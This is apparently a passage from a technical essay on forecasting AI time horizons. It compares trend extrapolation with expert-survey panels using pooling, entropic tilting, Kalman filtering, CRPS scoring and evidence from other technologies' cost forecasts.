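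The linear pool is preferable when the forecaster thinks one of the sources is roughly right but doesn't know which. In that case, growth either continues at the recent pace or falls back to the old one, and a horizon between the two forecasts isn't necessarily the most likely result. If the two forecasts were further apart, the linear pool would have two peaks, while the logarithmic pool would have a single peak between them, where neither forecast puts much probability. But the linear pool's variance includes the disagreement between the sources as well as their own uncertainty, so the pool is too wide if each source was already well calibrated.

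The logarithmic pool suits two imperfect forecasts of the same process, but it gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability in either one. For example, if the survey gave zero probability to anything above eight hours, the pool would too, however likely such a result was under the trend.

Both methods fail if the actual outcome falls outside the range that the sources cover. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) pools the scenarios that central-bank staff write and adds a "backstop", a wide distribution for outcomes that none of the scenarios cover. In the AI example, the linear pool gives a 0.03% chance that the horizon exceeds 24 hours by the end of the year. Adding a backstop with 10% of the weight, centred between the sources and with a typical error of 1.6 doublings, raises this to 0.7% and hardly changes the centre of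 the forecast.

Adrian and colleagues also measure how much two forecasts overlap. Suppose someone draws an outcome from either the trend's or the survey's distribution, with equal chances, and an ideal judge estimates the probability that it came from each. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the wrong source. It is 0.5 for identical forecasts and approaches zero as the overlap disappears. For the trend and the survey it is 0.36, so the single result in January will provide rather little evidence about which source deserves more trust.

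### Entropic tilting

Entropic tilting makes the smallest change to a distribution, usually the model's, that meets an outside condition. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, give the general solution. If the condition fixes the expected value of some function $s(y)$, the new distribution is

$$f(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{\tau s(y)},$$

with the number $\tau$ chosen so that the condition holds. In a simulation, each value drawn from $p$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\tau s(y)}$.

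We tilt the trend's distribution so that its mean on the logarithmic scale equals the experts' 3.4 hours. Because the distribution is a bell curve on that scale, tilting shifts it without changing its width, and the 80% interval runs from 2.0 to 5.8 hours. The trend still determines the spread but no longer affects the centre.

LEAP published medians, so a condition on the median matches the survey more closely. The trend gives an 8.6% chance of a horizon below 3.4 hours, but the condition requires 50%. Tilting therefore multiplies every probability below 3.4 hours by 5.8 and every probability above it by 0.55. The 80% interval now runs from 2.5 to 8.7 hours, because the upper half keeps the trend's long tail. The probability density also drops abruptly at 3.4 hours, which is implausible. If the panel's quartiles are available, adding them as conditions replaces this one large jump with several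 smaller ones.

| Method | Median | 80% interval | Chance above 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 6.0 hours | 3.5–10.2 hours | 4.8% |
| Precision weighting, independent errors | 4.9 hours | 3.2–7.5 hours | 0.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.9 hours | 2.7–8.9 hours | 2.8% |
| Linear pool | 4.7 hours | 2.1–9.1 hours | 3.0% |
| Tilted to the survey's median | 3.4 hours | 2.5–8.7 hours | 2.6% |
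| Tilted to 3.4 hours as the mean | 3.4 hours | 2.0–5.8 hours | 0.1% |

Tallman and West recommend checking whether the condition suits the model by computing the effective sample size, $1/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights of the simulated values. With 10,000 simulated values, the effective sample size is 1,550 under the condition on the mean and about 3,100 under the condition on the median. Both are low, so the survey and the trend disagree too much for tilting to count as a small adjustment.

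The method's condition can also be relaxed to a bound. A forecaster might accept from the survey only that the centre should be no higher than 5 hours. Tallman and West prove that the smallest change satisfying such a bound moves the centre only as far as the bound, so the resulting distribution is centred on exactly 5 hours. The effective sample size is then about 8,250.

If $y$ follows a bell curve, no tilt can raise the mean of the horizon in hours, because its upper tail is too long. A computer working with 10,000 simulated values will return an answer anyway, by putting nearly all the weight on a few extreme ones. Working in doublings instead of hours avoids this problem.

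Tilting is the best choice when the forecaster trusts the outside number and needs the model for everything else. For example, if a model simulates whole paths to 2030, tilting it to match a survey for December 2026 also adjusts its forecasts for 2027 and later. But tilting makes the model match the survey figure exactly, however good or bad the survey is. If a panel's forecasts have probably been too low, the forecaster should correct the panel's figure before tilting.

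### Warning signs

If the deviation drifts in one direction, the path has the wrong slope. The table compares the record on later dates with a line that doubles every 207 days. The line starts at 20 minutes in April 2025, when METR added OpenAI's o3. The 2025 readings come from the old suite.

| Date | Record 80% horizon | 207-day line | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 0 |
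| 6 August 2025 | 25 minutes | 29 minutes | +0.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours | −0.4 |
| 8 May 2026 | 3.1 hours | 1.2 hours | −1.3 |

After August 2025, the gap moved in one direction only. This drift doesn't show when the line restarts from the current record, as it did in the worked forecast, because every restart sets the gap back to zero. When the gap keeps moving one way, the forecaster should loosen $\delta$ or replace the line. The forecaster should judge whether this is happening from the estimates the filter could have made at the time. Altuğ and Çakmaklı plot smoothed deviations for Brazil and Turkey, which use later data to revise earlier months and so tend to show a drift sooner than anyone could have noticed it.

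About 95% of new readings should fall within two standard errors of the filter's prediction. If fewer do, the intervals are too narrow. Mythos Preview was 2.6 standard errors away. One such miss can be chance, but a second within a year would suggest that the assumed shocks are too small. Precision weighting makes the problem worse, because every added source narrows the interval, even if the sources disagree. If the panel had forecast 24 hours instead of 3.4, the typical error of the combination would still have been 0.48 doublings. The survey's bell curve also puts a 7% chance on a horizon below the 1.5 hours that METR had already measured, even though a record can't fall.

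Changing a single number that nobody has estimated can also change the forecast. With independent errors, raising the trend's typical error from 0.6 to 1 lowers the forecast from 4.9 to 4.2 hours, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the forecast to 5.6 hours. Changing the assumed bias $b$ from zero to −0.5 gives 5.5 hours. Publishing 4.9 hours without these alternatives would hide that the figure mostly reflects the assumptions.

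The size of the shocks to the slope is the assumption most open to doubt. According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and that month. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor within a year, $\mu$ would rise from 0.24 to 0.45. The assumed shocks of 0.007 a month typically change $\mu$ by only 0.02 in a year. For a rise that large to be typical, the shocks would have to be about 0.06 a month, which would raise the trend's typical error to nearly 1.

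With simple precision weighting, evidence that AI progress can accelerate then perversely lowers the forecast to 4.2 hours, because it makes the trend less certain and so gives more weight to the survey, which predicts slower progress. The Kalman filter avoids most of this drop because future changes in the slope would add as much error to the panel's forecast as to the trend's. These changes widen the interval around the filter's forecast without moving its centre.

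## How the combination compares with trend extrapolation

Nobody appears to have published a test of the combined model against a plain trend line on AI data. The indirect evidence comes from the separate track records of surveys and trend lines, a few looser ways of combining them, and decades of cost data from other technologies. It mostly favours the trend line, but nearly all the AI evidence comes from about two years in which progress sped up.

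### A fair test

A forecaster can test a method by using only the data available at some past date to predict what came later. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues did this for 51 products and technologies, from transistors to beer. They estimated the yearly rate of decline from six years of a technology's costs, forecast the cost in every later year on record, then moved the six-year window forward and repeated the process.

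For AI, the forecaster would choose a date such as 1 July 2025 and use only the measurements and survey results publicly available by then. METR has since changed its task suite and corrected its statistical model, so the horizons on its website today differ from those a forecaster saw in 2025. The forecaster would also have to set the weights and error sizes beforehand, because with a handful of outcomes it is easy to find settings that would have beaten the trend. They would then use the trend alone, the survey alone and the combination to forecast the same quantity for the same date.

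A good score rewards a forecast for being close and for being honest about its uncertainty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does both:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx .$$

Here $y$ is the actual result, $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to a result of $x$ or lower, and $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a forecast that is a single number, the score is simply the size of the miss, so on a logarithmic scale its unit is doublings. For a bell curve with centre $\hat y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral becomes

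$$\sigma\left[z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\phi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\hat y}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. The combination's skill relative to the trend is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\sum \text{CRPS}_{\text{combination}}}{\sum \text{CRPS}_{\text{trend}}},$$

with the sums running over all the forecasts in the test. A skill of 10% means that the combination's scores were 10% lower, and a negative skill means that the trend did better.

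Suppose the trend gives 16 hours with a typical error of one doubling, and the combination gives 8 hours with a typical error of 0.8 doublings.

| Actual horizon | Trend's score | Combination's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.60 | 0.19 | 69% |
| 16 hours | 0.23 | 0.63 | −169% |
| 32 hours | 0.60 | 1.55 | −158% |

If the outcome is 32 hours, the combination scores worse because its forecast is both too low and too confident. Skill varies so much across plausible outcomes that we can't tell from a single result whether a method is good or just lucky.

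Many surveys publish only a median and quartiles, which aren't enough to compute this integral. The forecaster can then score intervals. If an interval from $l$ to $u$ should contain the result with probability $1-\alpha$, its score is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u).$$

A 50% interval from 4 to 16 hours is two doublings wide and scores 2 if the result falls inside. If the result is 32 hours, one doubling above the interval, the score is 6. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used a weighted average of such scores over several intervals. That average splits into parts for width, overprediction and underprediction, which shows why one method scored worse than another. The study also measured how often the results fell inside the 50% and 90% intervals.

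A skill figure is hard to judge on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. But in the sports data, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model that used only home advantage improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the markets improved on that by another 0.4, half as much. In a test on AI, the forecaster should likewise report how much the trend improves on assuming no progress. If the trend removes most of the error, even a small further gain may be worth having.

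### Why the test would take years

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute began its LEAP panel that summer, so both records are short. A forecaster could still make a one-year forecast every month, but forecasts made in January and February share eleven months, and a surprising model released in those months affects both. Adding benchmarks increases the evidence less than proportionally, because they all test the same models.

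Lafond and colleagues had the same problem, since errors from overlapping windows on one technology are not independent. They simulated many artificial datasets of the same size and noise, ran the whole procedure on each, and checked whether the real errors were within the range that chance would produce. They also had data on 51 technologies, most of which were largely unrelated, whereas AI is only one technology.

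A rough calculation shows how much data the comparison needs. Suppose the combination improves the average score by a share $d$ of the trend's score, and the improvement varies from one outcome to the next with a standard deviation of $s$. The average gain exceeds two standard errors once the number of independent outcomes reaches

$$n=\left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2 .$$

If $d$ is 10% and $s$ is 50%, the test needs 100 outcomes. A gain of 20% would still require 25, which would take 25 years to collect from one-year forecasts of a single series.

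As a shortcut, researchers might use AI forecasters to create a survey for every month since 2023. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a forecasting tournament that ended in September 2026. Their developers can give them a snapshot of past data and ask the same question again with different information, which no human panel can do, because people remember what happened. The underlying language model would have to predate the outcomes, or its forecasts might just repeat what was in its training data. Even then, the results would describe a panel of AI systems, whose biases may differ from those of LEAP's experts.

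### How surveys have done

The clearest record of a panel forecasting AI benchmarks comes from AI Digest's survey for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and counted 421 respondents. The last column below, which is not from the review, shows the panel's predicted progress as a share of actual progress. For percentage scores, it measures progress in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because log odds are linear in capability in the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, has its own scale, on which 1 is the level of human experts.

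| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 144% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 99% |

The panel was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, so the table shows no clear bias. It makes the panel look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Respondents who answered after the announcement started from scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Measured from 71.7%, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified implied about twice as much progress as occurred.

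The review examined respondents' written reasons for their Cybench forecasts, whose median was 20 points too low. Some respondents had argued only that the benchmark seemed hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A trend line would have corrected the first mistake, so Cybench is probably the best single case in the record for the combination.

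Trend extrapolation would not have helped with revenue. The panel expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year from a baseline that was already months out of date. Even from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion, tripling gives only $19.2 billion, which is also too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

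Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average squared difference between these probabilities and the results was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks doesn't carry over to other kinds of question.

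LEAP's record is worse. AI passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecasts for both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro a year early, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were at 94% by September 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

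The most striking miss came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, where the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His review covers questions he found interesting, many about mathematics and coding, where progress has been fastest. Forecasters did well on slower-moving matters, and most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

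On FrontierMath, AI Digest's panel forecast the 2025 result almost perfectly around the start of that year. LEAP's panel answered more than half a year later, with more data, but its forecast for 2026 was far too low. The most likely reason is that the panels drew different kinds of people. AI Digest's respondents came mostly through its newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A forecaster therefore can't measure the bias $b$ on one panel and apply it to another. Choosing the panel may matter more than choosing the method that combines its answers with the trend.

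### How trend lines have done

Ho and colleagues ran a small backtest on their capability scores. They fitted a straight line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it a year. The line was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult starting date, just before the first reasoning models, which account for every later advance of the frontier in their data. The small error is encouraging given that date, but it comes from only one backtest on one series.

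A small error on this scale can also be a large error in hours. When they let a computer choose where the trend bends, it put the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. A forecast that kept the old slope for a year after the bend would have been 0.34 units too low, which is a factor of 3.5 in the time horizon by their conversion formula.

A trend forecaster can try to notice such a bend and switch to the new slope. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened. With moderate noise, their method caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has really sped up, and the method catches 90% of real cases. An alarm is then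 correct only

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.38}\approx 37\%$$

of the time. A forecaster who redraws the line at every alarm will often be chasing noise. People with inside knowledge of the companies could help here, because they may know whether there is a reason for the jump.

Todd tended to forecast about halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one since 2024, which informally combined the two. Progress followed the faster trend, and he concludes that he was too slow. In his formal forecasts, three results fell within his stated range, and his forecasts for the other two were far too low.

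Whether he should have chosen the fast trend depends on how sure he could have been at the time. Suppose the two trends differ by $D$ doublings on the target date, and the faster one has a chance $p$ of continuing. The halfway forecast misses by $D/2$ either way, so its squared error is $D^2/4$. Betting everything on the fast trend gives zero error if it continues and $D^2$ if it doesn't, for an expected squared error of $(1-p)D^2$. The bet is better only if

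$$(1-p)\,D^2<\frac{D^2}{4},\qquad\text{that is,}\quad p>75\%.$$

With a year of data on the faster trend and no settled explanation for it, few people could have claimed 75% confidence. For doubling times of four and seven months, the halfway forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6 after a year whichever trend continues, while a forecast that follows the wrong trend is off by a factor of 2.4. I think choosing the halfway forecast was reasonable, even though it happened to be less accurate.

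Keeping the weights fixed would have been a mistake. Each new model on the faster line is evidence for that line, so its weight should have risen during 2025, as it would in a Kalman filter. Todd did shift toward the faster line, and reports that his forecasts were more accurate after the end of that year. He also corrected a separate error, which was to treat a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is equal to a rise from 10% to 20%.

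He ranks other forecasters in the opposite order from what many people would guess, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind and AI experts somewhat closer. Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, expecting within six months what took between six and eighteen. Averaging their forecasts with a survey panel's would have cancelled some of the error, whereas combining the panel with the trend could not when both were too low. However, company leaders have obvious reasons to promise fast progress, and they might be just as optimistic in a year when progress stalls.

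### Survey answers as inputs to a trend model

The closest published exercise to the combined model put survey answers into a model of computing power. In May 2023, Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as training grows, to estimate how much computation a transformative AI would need. It then projects budgets, hardware and algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford that much. Epoch took the default inputs from historical trends.

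A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who stopped updating their answers at the end of October 2022. Some of its questions matched inputs to Epoch's model. Hadshar and the Institute replaced only those inputs with the forecasters' answers and reran the model. The bottom row shows the same groups' answers when the Institute asked them directly about transformative AI.

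| | Epoch's trends | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Median arrival in the model | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | – | 16% | 3.75% |

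Replacing the inputs delayed the median by 16 years for the experts and 29 for the superforecasters. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress. Some forecasters wrote that they expected the past pace to slow. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, and that growth as fast as the 44-fold rise in efficiency on a standard image task usually falls back towards the average. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres. Spending growth of 6–20% a year now looks much too low, although total investment is not the same as the cost of one training run.

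The comparison was not quite fair to the forecasters, because Epoch could draw on research that came out after the tournament closed. The model's output varies from run to run, so the dates are averages of five runs. None of the arrival dates has resolved yet.

The gap between the last two rows is the more useful result. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070, but their direct answer was 3.75%. They may not have worked out what their inputs implied, or they may have rejected the model. The direct question asked about a year in which world output exceeds every earlier year's by at least 15%, and a person can expect computation to grow rapidly without expecting it to raise output that much. If the superforecasters did reject the model, running it on their inputs leaves out their main objection.

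The adapted inflation model uses the panel's forecast of the final quantity, so its result still reflects the objection, along with any bias the panel has about that quantity. For a panel like this one, the choice of how to use its answers changes the 2070 probability by a factor of 14, more than any choice of weights does in the worked example.

### Evidence from other technologies

Other technologies offer what AI lacks, many separate histories. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the falling cost of 53 technologies as a random walk with a steady drift on a logarithmic scale. They found that a single formula described the size of extrapolation errors well across all of them. In its simplest form, which Lafond and colleagues also use, the expected squared error after $\tau$ years is

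$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where $K$ is the typical random variation in the yearly rate and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from a wrong slope. With five yearly changes, the typical error is $1.1K$ after one year and $3.2K$ after five. For computer memory, where the full record gives a $K$ of 0.383, the typical five-year error is a factor of 3.4. For solar panels, with a $K$ of 0.153, it is a factor of 1.6.

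The formula gives a trend forecaster a tested estimate of how wrong the forecast will probably be, which most survey panels don't have. However, it assumes that the average rate never changes, and AI's did in 2024. Discarding the data from before the change reduces $m$, but for a forecast two years ahead, using 2.5 years of data instead of seven makes the typical error only 18% larger. That increase is worth accepting if the older data come from a different regime.

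More information about the causes of progress doesn't always improve the forecast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, performed best. But Lafond and colleagues found that it beat a simple time trend only slightly, even when they gave it the actual future production. Production had grown so steadily that knowing it added little to knowing the date. The same may be true of training compute in AI, in which case a model based on compute will differ from a trend line only when compute departs from its own trend.

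None of these studies includes experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with model-based ones for six energy technologies. They collected forecasts that experts had made since 2007, produced their own from time trends and Wright's law using only earlier data, and checked both against 2019 costs. According to the researchers' account in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, and the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often.

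Both methods also overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. So for at least four technologies, the models were closer and both methods erred in the same direction. For those technologies, any weighted average of the two medians would have been less accurate than the models' median alone. The researchers warn against generalising, because the technologies were few and related, and the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. Policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in those years, so the errors may reflect one surprise rather than several independent ones.

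Wind power had such a surprise in the second half of the 2010s. According to Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, the cost of onshore wind fell two to four times as fast for each doubling of installed capacity in those years as it had over the long run. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed this, and the experts whom the laboratory surveyed in 2015 missed it too. Even the low costs to which they gave only a 10% chance were too high. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*, the follow-up survey from 2020, found that experts expected future costs to be 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015. LEAP's members may revise their forecasts in the same way, which would make their next forecasts more accurate than their past ones.

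Such panels are often overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual results fall outside experts' ranges too often. If the forecaster uses an overconfident panel's stated ranges without adjusting them, the combined model gives the panel too much weight.

A better way to use experts may be to ask them about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised, but not what it would cost. They then used data on older technologies to estimate how fast costs usually fall for designs of that kind. For solar thermal power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs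 by 83–100%. For AI, a panel could estimate how many months pass between training and release, or how much of a company's research budget already goes to reinforcement learning, and the forecaster could work out the effect on the trend. Nobody knows yet whether the answers would be reliable, and companies might forbid their staff to give them.

### When each method should win

Tsai and colleagues note in their review that no method of technology forecasting is generally accepted as superior. The errors of the two sources decide the matter in each case. Write $a$ for the trend's average error, $b$ for the survey's, $\sigma_m^2$ for the variance of the trend's error and $c$ for the covariance between the two. Moving a little weight from the trend to the survey lowers the expected squared error only if

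$$ab+c<a^2+\sigma_m^2 .$$

Suppose the trend is right on average, with a typical error of 0.6 doublings, and $c$ is 0.24. The left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.36, so a small enough weight on the survey improves the forecast, even if the survey's bias is large. Now suppose the trend is on average 0.5 doublings too low and the survey 1.2 too low. The left side rises to 0.84 and the right side to 0.61, so any weight on the survey makes the forecast worse. LEAP's early record looks like this second case.

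If progress slowed, the forecast errors would change direction. A trend line continues at the old pace until enough weaker-than-expected models have been released to lower its slope, while a panellist may hear about a training pause, a late power plant or a failed training run months earlier. Had growth fallen back to its pre-2024 pace, Todd's halfway forecasts would have been too high, and LEAP's most cautious members would now have the best record. The surveys have missed on many questions since 2024, but nearly all the misses have the same cause, so they are closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

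For forecasts up to about a year ahead on a measure with a steady record, I would rely mostly on the recent trend and give a general expert panel little weight. The trend has less time to change over a short period, and so far such panels have mainly added an expectation of a slowdown that didn't come. I would give the panel more weight if its members had stated a specific reason for a change of pace, or if the same panel had forecast well before, as AI Digest's did on benchmarks.

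Trend extrapolation doesn't work for a new benchmark, which has no trend to extend, or for a nearly saturated one, whose trend can't continue. Forecasters then have to use judgement, which can also fail. Some respondents on AI Digest's panel expected SWE-bench Verified to reach its practical ceiling of about 90% within the year, but it reached only 81%.

The combination is most likely to beat trend extrapolation two or three years ahead, when the trend's error has grown and the panel has had reason to think about money, electricity and regulation. It should do better if the panel's errors are largely independent of the trend's and its members disagree with the trend for reasons not reflected in the past data. At ten years, the formula for extrapolation errors gives a trend based on 2.5 years of data a typical error of about $7K$. If we assume $K$ is 0.7 doublings a year, that is a factor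 of about 30 in either direction, so even a panel with a poor record could improve on the trend.
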